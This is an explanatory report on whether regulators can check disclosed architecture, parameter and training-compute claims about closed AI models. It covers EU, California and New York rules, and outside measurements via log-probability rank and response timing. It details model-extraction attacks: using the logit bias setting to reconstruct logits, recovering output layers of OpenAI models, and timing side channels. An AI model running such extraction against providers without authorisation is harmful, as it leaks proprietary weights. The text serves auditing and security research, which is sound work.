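# Can regulators check claims about closed AI models from the outside? What outputs, timing and behaviour reveal about architecture and compute

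## What AI companies must disclose, and what an outsider can observe

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, private. Customers can use the model only through the developer's service, such as a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive answers. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are mostly closed. Their developers publish little about the models' size, design or the amount of computation used to train them.

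Some laws now require companies to give regulators information that they do not give the public. The companies write these disclosures themselves. A regulator can demand more documents or access to the model, but black-box access is a cheaper source of evidence. Anyone with an account can send a model text, read the response and time it, without seeing the weights, code or hardware. Researchers have used this access to estimate the internal dimensions of commercial models, and to detect services whose answers differ from those of the model they advertise. How far a regulator could rely on such estimates depends partly on what companies have to declare, and how precisely.

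### How a language model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed, usually at between 50,000 and 250,000. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, or width. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens and then transforms the result. The number of layers is the model's depth. This design is called the transformer, and nearly all current language models are variants of it.

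The parameters are all the learned values in those layers and in the vocabulary tables at either end. In a basic transformer, a layer of width d has about 12 × d² parameters, so a model with L layers has about 12 × L × d². GPT-3, whose design OpenAI published in 2020, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The formula gives 174 billion parameters, close to the official figure of 175 billion. A narrower model with more layers could have the same total, so someone who learns only the width can limit the range of possible parameter counts but can't determine the exact count.

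GPT-3 was a dense model, meaning it used all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many parallel blocks, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Such a model therefore has a total parameter count and a smaller active count, which is the number of parameters it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published weights, has 671 billion total parameters but only about 37 billion active ones. The total determines how much memory the model takes up, while the active count determines most of the arithmetic per token and therefore much of the speed and running cost.

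After the last layer, the model turns its final list of numbers into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability of that token coming next is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

and the log probability is the logarithm of p_i. The service picks a token in line with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the text. Some also have a logit bias setting, with which a user can raise or lower the score of chosen tokens.

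A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill it processes the prompt, handling many tokens in parallel. In decode it writes the answer token by token, and the hardware must read the active parameters from memory again at each step. A user notices prefill as the time to first token and decode as the pace at which the rest appears. Providers often cut the cost of both stages by quantization, storing each parameter with fewer bits. A quantized model tends to behave much like the original, though not identically, which raises the question of how much quantization a provider can apply before the model is no longer the one it documented.

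Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training a dense model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameter should change.

### Four claims a regulator might want to check

- **Architecture type.** Is the model a transformer, and is it dense or a mixture of experts?
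- **Parameter count.** How many parameters does it have in total, and how many are active for each token?
- **Training compute.** How many operations did training take, and did the number cross a legal threshold?
- **Identity.** Is the model that answers requests the one in the documentation? A provider might serve a smaller or more heavily quantized model under the same name, a practice known as model substitution.

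Architecture and parameter count are properties of the model that is running now, so in principle they can leave traces in every answer. Training compute is part of the model's history, and two models of identical size and design may have used very different amounts because one was trained on ten times as much text. A claim about identity, meaning that the provider is serving the documented model, has to remain true over time. A single check cannot establish this, because a provider that served the documented model in March may have replaced it by June.

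### What the EU requires, and who sees it

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market at that date, providers have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the duties. It gained its powers to compel and fine providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

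The central provision is Article 53 of the EU AI Act. The version on the European Commission's *Article 53* page requires a provider to draw up technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page reproduces the Act's list of minimum contents, which includes the model's architecture and number of parameters, the design of the model and its training, the computational resources used for training, and known or estimated energy consumption. The only document that Article 53 requires the provider to publish is a summary of the training content.

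Companies that build products on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, are separately entitled to information about that model. The list on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page includes the architecture and number of parameters, but not training compute.

The Act's first major revision left these provisions unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page has the text of the amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation mainly postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images and lightened paperwork for smaller firms. In its consolidated text of the Act, the European Commission flags every passage that the Omnibus changed, and it flags none in Article 53.

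How much detail a provider has to give depends largely on a voluntary Code of Practice. Signing it is one way to demonstrate compliance. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent company to stay out. Companies outside the Code still owe everything in Annex XI. The Code comes with a template, the *Model Documentation Form*, which sets a different level of detail for each kind of reader:

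| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | Same | Same |
| Total parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Nothing |
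| Training time | Days elapsed, and days of use by chip type | A range in months | Nothing |
| Compute for a benchmark task when running | At least two significant figures | Same | Nothing |
| Evidence of authenticity, where available | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

The ranges for parameter count are wide. One runs from 100 billion to 500 billion, and the top one is "more than 1 trillion". A business that buys access to one of the largest models may learn nothing more exact, even though Annex XII refers to the "number of parameters". The form's example of an acceptable architecture description is "a transformer architecture", which would be true of nearly every model on the market and doesn't show whether the model is dense. The form also has no separate line for active parameters, though the AI Office could probably estimate the number from the benchmark line, since running a model takes about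 two operations per active parameter for each token.

The form's authenticity line comes closest to establishing which model is in use. For a model that the provider distributes as a file, the suggested evidence is a secure hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. For a model behind a service, it is the service's web address. The address does not show which weights produce the responses, so for closed models this evidence is little help in detecting whether the provider has substituted another model.

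Most of this information stays in the provider's files until someone asks for it. The Code, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page, limits each AI Office request to what is "strictly necessary" for its tasks at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Downstream providers receive the information meant for them without asking and can request more, normally getting an answer within 14 days. Providers must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, which would let an investigator compare a past declaration with past measurements. The Code only encourages signatories to consider disclosing information to the public.

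All recipients of the disclosed information must keep it confidential, so an independent researcher who measures a closed model usually has no official figure to check the result against. A regulator with access to the official figure may lack an independent measurement. Under the present rules, only the AI Office or experts working for it could compare the two.

The AI Office can also check whether the figures in a declaration are consistent with one another. Multiplying the days of chip use by the speed of the chips and the share of that speed achieved in training should give roughly the declared number of operations. A calculation from the parameter count and the amount of training data should give roughly the same number. This ought to catch careless reporting, but a provider that wanted to mislead could make the numbers agree.

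### The 10^25 threshold and the 30% margin

Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the consolidated articles, shows the figure unchanged after the Omnibus. A provider of a model above this threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, but the duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

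The threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update it, but the report said the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Providers estimate their own training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider should make the estimate before its large pre-training run begins, since it has to plan and reserve the hardware by then. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes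 how the provider calculated it.

There are two accepted routes to the number. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H their peak speed in operations per second and U the average fraction of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's worked examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on processors with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilization of 50%, this is about 10^23 FLOP.

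The other route starts from the model's design and counts the operations in each training step. For some large dense transformers the European Commission allows a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the total number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The restriction to dense models is important. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the model's 37 billion active parameters give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters gives about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. An outsider who knew the total size and the amount of data exactly, but assumed the model was dense, would wrongly conclude that it exceeded the threshold.

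What counts as training is also partly a legal question. The European Commission's general rule is that providers must count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 synthetic samples for private use and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments that contributed only to its staff's knowledge, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training. In distillation, where a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, it may also leave out the training of the larger model. A distilled model can therefore be very capable and still have a low official compute figure. An outsider with a complete record of a company's chip use would still need to know what each job was for to calculate that figure.

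The estimate has to be accurate, in the provider's "best judgement", to within 30% of the reported value. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to get, especially before training has finished. A provider that reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold, may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. For any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

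Outside evidence would have to show a discrepancy larger than that to contradict a provider's declared figure. An estimate accurate to within a factor of two could not settle a dispute about a model close to the threshold, but it could disprove a declaration of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 3 × 10^25.

### California and New York

The two American state laws closest to the EU's rules require a different kind of information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models (models that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, and the statute does not specify an acceptable error. A developer that releases such a model must publish a transparency report with the release date, the supported languages and kinds of output, the intended uses and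 any restrictions on use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their assessments of those risks for each new model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

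Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law requires a developer to disclose a model's architecture, parameter count or exact training compute, in public or to the state. A reader can infer only a lower bound on compute, because a developer that publishes a report under SB 53's requirement in effect concedes that training took more than 10^26 operations. If a developer publishes nothing, the model may be below that threshold or the developer may be breaking the law. In these two states, then, the compute claim a regulator might want to check would mostly be the implicit claim that a model falls outside the statute.

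### What reaches an outsider

A customer of a closed model can always see the text it returns, how long it takes to respond and what the company charges. Some APIs also return log probabilities. All of these depend partly on the model and partly on other things. The text may have been filtered or shaped by hidden instructions that the provider adds to the prompt. Response time varies with the network, the hardware and how many other customers' requests the same chips are handling. The price includes whatever profit or loss the company has chosen to accept.

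None of these observations measures training compute directly. An outsider would have to derive it from estimates of active parameters and training data, each with its own error. The table shows which of the other declared facts each observation might bear on.

| What an outsider observes | What produces it | Declared facts it might help to check |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | The parameters and training data; also filters and hidden instructions | Identity of the served model; parameter count, through how much the model has memorised |
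| Log probabilities, where the API returns them | The logits, after any changes the provider makes to them | Width, as one part of the architecture; identity |
| Response times | Active parameters and depth; also hardware, quantization, load and network | Active parameter count; architecture type; identity |
| Price per token | Cost of serving; also profit margin and competition | Active parameter count, roughly |

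## How output probabilities revealed the width of commercial models

Outsiders got their first exact figures about the design of closed commercial models from log probabilities. Early in 2024, two research teams independently showed that anyone could work out a model's width if its API returned log probabilities and let users adjust the scores of chosen tokens. One team measured the widths of five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs, and as of late 2026 most leading models no longer return the data the method needs.

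### Why logits carry a trace of the width

After its last layer, a model of width d holds a list of d numbers, the hidden vector, which represents the text so far. The model converts this list into logits with a fixed table of learned numbers, the output matrix, which has one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden vector and adds up the results. In symbols,

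z = W × h

where h is the hidden vector, W the output matrix and z the list of logits. The hidden vector changes with every prompt, but the output matrix stays the same. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096 therefore computes 100,000 logits from only 4,096 numbers, and most conceivable combinations of logits can never occur.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens makes the constraint visible:

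| Token | Row of the output matrix | Logit for prompt 1, hidden vector (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, hidden vector (3, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, hidden vector (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose an outsider can see the logits but not the matrix or the hidden vectors. The logits for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 plus those for prompt 2. The outsider could work out the multipliers, 2 and 1, from the logits of tokens A and B alone, then use them to predict the logits of C, D and E correctly. The same method would work for any further prompt, because every list of two numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). In a model of width 3, the prediction would normally fail for the third prompt and first work for the fourth.

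The rank of a collection of logit vectors is the largest number of them that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The rank can't exceed the model's width, and it equals the width if the prompts are varied enough and the output matrix has no redundant columns. A researcher can therefore measure the width by collecting more logit vectors than the largest plausible width and finding the value at which the rank stops rising.

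Yang and colleagues described this constraint in 2018 as the "softmax bottleneck", a limit on what a language model can express. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) recounts how the 2024 work showed that it also leaks information through an API.

APIs return log probabilities instead of logits, but this makes little difference, because a token's log probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token in that response. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, removed this unknown number by subtracting each vector's average from all its entries. The same limit on rank applies to the resulting vectors.

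A bigger obstacle was that APIs listed only the few most likely tokens. Users could get around this by using the logit bias setting to add a large amount to an unlikely token's score, which pushed the token into the list, and then correcting for the addition. By repeating this, they could find the scores of as many tokens as they wanted.

### Tests on models of known width

Computers round their numbers, so no logit vector is an exact combination of others. Both teams therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much of the variation in a set of vectors lies along each independent direction. The real directions have large values, and those created by rounding have tiny ones. The teams estimated the width by counting the large values before the sharp drop.

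Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six models with published weights:

| Model | True width | Measured width |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The team traced the off-by-one error on Pythia 1.4B to a normalization step that removes a dimension. The estimate for GPT-2 Small was further off because the model's hidden vectors occupy only 757 of the 768 available dimensions. The method measures the dimensions a model uses, so a result slightly below the declared width would not be evidence that the declaration was false.

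### What OpenAI confirmed

Carlini and colleagues then measured only five commercial models, all from OpenAI, for which they had advance permission. One member of the team worked at OpenAI. Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 were also exposed.

| Model | Width | Cost of measuring the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
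| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI told the team that every width was exactly right. It let the team publish the first three because it had already retired those models, but asked the team to keep the two GPT-3.5-turbo widths secret.

The team also recovered the output matrices of ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. It compared them with the real weights, found them nearly identical and deleted the data. It did not try this on the other three models, to protect their weights. Outputs alone cannot determine the matrix exactly. If someone doubled every number in the toy model's output matrix and halved every hidden vector, the logits would stay the same. For a real model, the team recovered the matrix multiplied by an unknown square matrix, so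 it needed OpenAI's help to align the result with the real weights.

The output matrix is a small part of a model. At a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about 410 million parameters, while the whole model has at least several billion. The rank argument does not apply to the earlier layers because they contain steps that are not simple multiplications. The team's web summary, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says "Probably not" on whether the attack could be extended to recover the whole model.

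### The public estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues had no such arrangement with OpenAI, so they could publish their estimate of the model's width but not confirm it. They tested their method on small open models with widths from 512 to 1,024, and the drop came exactly at the true width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 output vectors from gpt-3.5-turbo. They estimated that learning about a model this way costs under $1,000.

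This time the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues interpreted this as a width of about 4,096, reasoning that widths are traditionally powers of two and that faulty outputs can only raise the apparent rank. About 500 corrupted vectors would make a model of width 4,096 look like one of width 4,600.

The second half of this argument is sound, but the first is fairly weak. None of the widths of GPT-3 (12,288), babbage-002 (1,536) and two of the original LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656) is a power of two. Google's open model Gemma 2 27B, released later in 2024, has a width of 4,608, which is inside the measured range and would require no corrupted outputs. The data directly support an upper limit of about 4,650. OpenAI knows whether 4,096 is right, as do Carlini and colleagues if the version they measured had the same width, but neither has published the answer.

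Wherever someone could check the method's result, it was exact or within 1.5% of the true width. But the raw result was ambiguous by about 12% on a live service that sometimes returned slightly different answers to the same request. A regulator might run into the same difficulty. A confidential official figure would have resolved the ambiguity.

### A security flaw or an audit tool

Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability and reported it to the affected companies before publishing. Finlayson and colleagues saw it as a feature that providers might keep, because it would let customers check what they are buying.

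Their argument depends on the set of all logit vectors that a model can produce, which they call its image. In the toy model, this is a flat plane inside a five-dimensional space. Two models of the same width will almost never have the same image, so the image can serve as a model's signature. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved many versions during training. An output from one version of the 70-million-parameter model fitted only that version's image, and not even the images of the versions saved just before and after it.

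A customer who recorded a model's image could therefore notice some changes that the provider had not announced:

| What the customer observes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same logits, same image | No update |
| Different logits, same image | A new hidden prompt, or retraining of only part of the model |
| An image that differs in a few dimensions | A light fine-tuning method called LoRA |
| A different image | Full fine-tuning |

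Finlayson and colleagues thought this would build trust and do providers little harm, since knowing the width doesn't help a competitor build a better model. Carlini and colleagues largely agreed about the immediate harm and saw no practical consequences from exposing one layer. They worried more about what future extensions of the attack might recover.

The evidence that output probabilities can be used for auditing is weaker than the evidence that they reveal a model's width. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated the signature on open models but did not catch a commercial provider making a secret change, and they left the detection of LoRA updates to future work. A match is strong evidence that two services use the same output matrix, but it would not rule out changes to the earlier layers, which hold most of the parameters. Nor would a mismatch rule out copying, because a provider could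 slightly fine-tune a copied open model to avoid a match.

### What width leaves undetermined

A dense transformer has roughly 12 × depth × width² parameters, but the logits do not reveal its depth. At a width of 4,096, a dense model with 32 layers has about 6.4 billion parameters, and one with 64 layers has about 12.9 billion. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models of this width had around 7 billion parameters, and guessed that GPT-3.5-turbo used about as many for each token. They added that its total could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts.

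Published models show how much higher. All three of these have a width of 4,096:

| Model | Type | Layers | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Dense | 32 | 6.7 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Mixture of experts | 32 | 47 billion |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Mixture of experts | 94 | 235 billion |

LLaMA 7B and Mixtral have the same width and depth, but their total parameter counts differ by a factor of seven. Knowing a model's exact width is not enough to place it in one of the eight broad size ranges in the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, and it reveals very little about training compute.

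Width is more useful alongside other information. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed a 350-million-parameter model of width 1,024 and a 1.3-billion-parameter model of width 2,048, so the sizes of ada and babbage were easy to guess once their widths were known. A regulator could use a provider's declaration in the same way. If a provider declared a dense model of 7 billion parameters and the measured width was 12,288, each layer would have about 1.8 billion parameters, leaving room for only about four layers. Nobody builds large language models in that shape, so the regulator would have good reason to question the declaration.

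The most direct check would be to compare the measured width with a declared one. The form doesn't ask for the width, so the AI Office would have to request it separately. Agreement between the two numbers would be weaker evidence if the provider expected the test, because Carlini and colleagues showed that a provider could make a model look wider than it is.

### How providers restricted their APIs

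Carlini and colleagues had thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the companies in December and gave them the customary 90 days to respond. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic did not have to change its API because it had never offered a logit bias setting.

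OpenAI kept both logit bias and log probabilities but separated them. A user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* reported that after 3 March, a bias still affected which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the log probabilities that the API returned. This made the measurement more expensive but still possible. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that a user could reconstruct logits from the bias setting alone, though they estimated that their attack was ten times cheaper with both features together. Finlayson and colleagues considered cost a poor safeguard because one person could pay for the first full measurement and share the result, making each further output much cheaper to obtain. They thought removing logit bias altogether would work, but would also take away a tool that customers use to block unwanted words.

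Providers have since mostly withdrawn the log probabilities themselves. At OpenAI this coincided with the introduction of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A post in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* dates the change to o1-preview, the first such model. OpenAI partly restored log probabilities in later models. Users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and received some log probabilities with reasoning switched off, though several of the models returned server errors when users requested more than one alternative token.

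OpenAI's current rules on log probabilities depend on the model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support them. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log probability settings from any request that uses reasoning. Developers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, released in November, does not mention log probabilities. OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models.

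Google has been less consistent. Its *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* advertised log probabilities for up to 20 alternative tokens at each step. Users in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* then reported that the feature had disappeared from Gemini 2.5 in October 2025 without an announcement. It evidently returned, because in spring 2026 users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* complained that it had just stopped working on Gemini 3 and 3.1, and then on 2.5 as well. A few months later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* on Google's forum, a developer, J_Kvt, reported that it worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on newer models, and asked whether this was a bug. The reply, which predates Gemini 4, was that this was intended and that 3.x models no longer return log probabilities.

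The other two large American providers offer even less. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers requests written for OpenAI's software, lists log probabilities and logit bias as ignored. Anthropic's newer models also reject changes to temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens. xAI's *Inference API* reference states that Grok 4.20 and later models silently ignore requests for log probabilities.

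Only the changes of early 2024 have a documented connection to the width measurements. OpenAI and Google gave no reason in their notices of the later withdrawals. They may have wanted to prevent model theft, since detailed probabilities also help a competitor train a copy, but the cause may be partly technical. The public can no longer repeat the 2024 measurements on most leading models. A regulator that can demand access to a model could ask for log probabilities as part of that access. Outsiders without that power have had to look for other signals, and one later method, NightVision, uses response times.

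## What response times reveal when probabilities are restricted

Customers can still time a provider's responses if it stops returning log probabilities. Response times depend partly on a model's design, because larger models do more arithmetic per request. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) inferred the depth of three small image-recognition networks from their running time on the same type of processor used for calibration.

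In July 2026, a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center applied the idea to language models in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their method, NightVision, combines response times with a limited number of log probabilities to estimate a model's width, depth and parameter count. They tested it on 32 open models. For those with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about half on average. An earlier timing study more firmly established whether a model reads text strictly from left to right, which is a much narrower question.

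### Why long prompts take longer in deeper models

During prefill, a prompt passes through the model's layers one after another. If everything else is equal, a model with twice as many layers takes about twice as long.

Each layer does two main kinds of computation. The first is attention, in which each token takes in information from the tokens before it. This requires comparing about 50 million pairs of tokens in every layer for a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and about 200 million for a prompt of 20,000. The computation for attention therefore grows with the square of the prompt length. It also grows in proportion to the model's width, because each comparison in a wider model involves longer lists of numbers. The second kind processes each token separately, so it grows only in proportion to the prompt length, but it grows with the square of the width.

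With short prompts, the work on individual tokens dominates. Attention overtakes it as the prompt gets longer, at well over 10,000 tokens in a typical model with 8 billion parameters. Ellis and colleagues used long prompts and very short answers, so that attention during prefill would account for most of the response time. They then approximated that time as

T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where L is the depth, ℓ the number of tokens in the prompt and d the width. The constant α covers fixed delays, and β is the time the system needs for each unit of attention work. The value of β depends on the chips, the serving software, the numerical precision and some details of the layers.

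### Different models with the same slope

Someone who times prompts of several lengths can plot the times against ℓ². The points should lie near a straight line with a slope of β × L × d. The slope is one number, and it contains three unknowns. These three setups would all produce the same line:

| Layers | Width | Speed of the hardware | Approximate parameters, if dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,096 | Normal | 6.4 billion |
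| 64 | 4,096 | Twice as fast | 12.9 billion |
| 64 | 2,048 | Normal | 3.2 billion |

More measurements would make the slope more precise but wouldn't show which setup produced it. NightVision estimates β by timing open reference models of known depth and width, and estimates the closed model's width from log probabilities. It then divides the slope by β and the width to get the depth.

If the target runs on different hardware from the reference models, the team applies a conversion factor. This requires timings of a group of models on the target's platform and assumes that changing platforms multiplies every model's time by roughly the same amount. The assumption held up fairly well between two NVIDIA data-center chips, the H200 and the A100, where the average error stayed at about 50%.

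Inferring a model's size from its response times can also fail badly. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut, 2026) timed six open models on a Mac Studio desktop and on a server with two A100s. With prompts of about 130,000 tokens, the server was 1.2 to 10.6 times faster, depending on the model. GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B each have about 3 billion active parameters. On the server, GLM took 33 seconds and Qwen about 47. On the Mac, Qwen took about 65 seconds and GLM roughly 350. An outsider judging size by speed would have concluded that Qwen was bigger from the server times and that GLM was bigger from the Mac times.

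This is an extreme comparison. The two machines differed in serving software and quantization format as well as chips, but an outsider usually doesn't know the software or quantization behind a closed service either. The researchers also timed each prompt length only once.

### Estimating the width from single log probabilities

NightVision assumes an API with no logit bias setting that returns only the log probability of the token the model has just picked. Ellis and colleagues collected many responses to each of a large set of prompts until they had log probabilities for the same tokens under many different prompts. The rank of the resulting table can't greatly exceed the model's width, for the same reason as in the 2024 measurements.

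The result is much harder to read than in 2024. The values decline gradually instead of dropping sharply at the true width, so the team has to estimate where the model's real dimensions end and rounding noise begins. With too few samples, the estimate is too low. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096, the team put the width between 1,655 and 3,077 even with the largest budget.

Across all 32 models the mean error in width was 23%. After rounding, the estimate was exactly right for four models and within 10% for twelve. The worst errors, on dense models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families, were between 49% and 64%.

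Mixture-of-experts models did much better, with a mean error of 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest that this is because such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. But the reason may simply be that the mixture-of-experts models they tested were narrow, and narrow models need fewer samples. None was wider than 2,048. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model that they did not test, is twice that width.

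### How errors carry over to depth and parameter count

NightVision's accuracy depends on whether the timing stage starts from the true width or from its own estimate:

| Models and method | Error in width | Error in depth | Error in parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 models | 23% | | |
| Models above 3 billion parameters, given an accurate width | | About 53% | About 53% |
| Larger models, using the estimated width throughout | About 40% | About 25% | About 65% |

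The equal errors in the second row are expected. When the width is known, the parameter count is roughly proportional to the depth, so any error in one appears in the other.

In the third row, the depth estimate improves even though the width estimate gets worse. This can happen because the slope gives the product of depth and width, so underestimating width raises the depth estimate. Suppose the timing stage underestimates the product by 50%, and the width estimate is 40% too low. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the depth estimate only 17% too low. The parameter count depends on the product multiplied by the width again, so the errors compound and that estimate is 70% too low. Ellis and colleagues don't explain the pattern, and the groups of models behind the two rows may differ, so this is only a possible explanation. In any case, the better figure for depth is weak evidence that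 the method measures depth well.

Some individual results were considerably better than the average:

| Model | True depth | Error in depth | True parameter count | Error in parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 layers | 16% | 7.6 billion | 14% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 32 layers | 20% | 7.3 billion | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 layers | 35% | 8.2 billion | 30% |

For models below 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100%, probably because attention takes up too little of the total time. Two larger Granite models also gave poor results. They accept only about 4,000 tokens, too few for attention to dominate the total time.

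The four Qwen3.5 models needed a separate line with a different slope. Most of the models in the study use standard attention in every layer, but Qwen3.5 replaces it in some layers with a mechanism whose compute grows only in proportion to prompt length. Applying the usual slope would therefore underestimate the number of layers in Qwen3.5. An outsider may not know whether a closed model has this kind of hybrid design. Ellis and colleagues suggest identifying the model's family first, but leave that to future work.

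The last step estimates the parameter count from depth and width by assuming typical proportions. By default, NightVision assumes the layer design of Meta's Llama models, which gives about 13 × depth × width² parameters, plus the vocabulary tables. In the tests, the team used a model's real proportions where it had them, but it would not have them for a closed model.

The default formula is a poor guide to the total size of a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and a width of 2,048. Even with these exact numbers, the formula gives about 3.2 billion parameters, which is close to the 3.4 billion active parameters but only about a tenth of the total.

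Even for a large dense model, an average error of 53% would usually be too large for checking a declaration. With an error of that size, an estimate of 300 billion parameters could come from a model with about 200 billion or about 640 billion, which fall in different size ranges on the EU's *Model Documentation Form*. Many estimates would be further off. Such an estimate might still expose a declaration that was wrong by a factor of ten, if the method worked as well on commercial services as it did in the laboratory.

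### The cost of the width estimate

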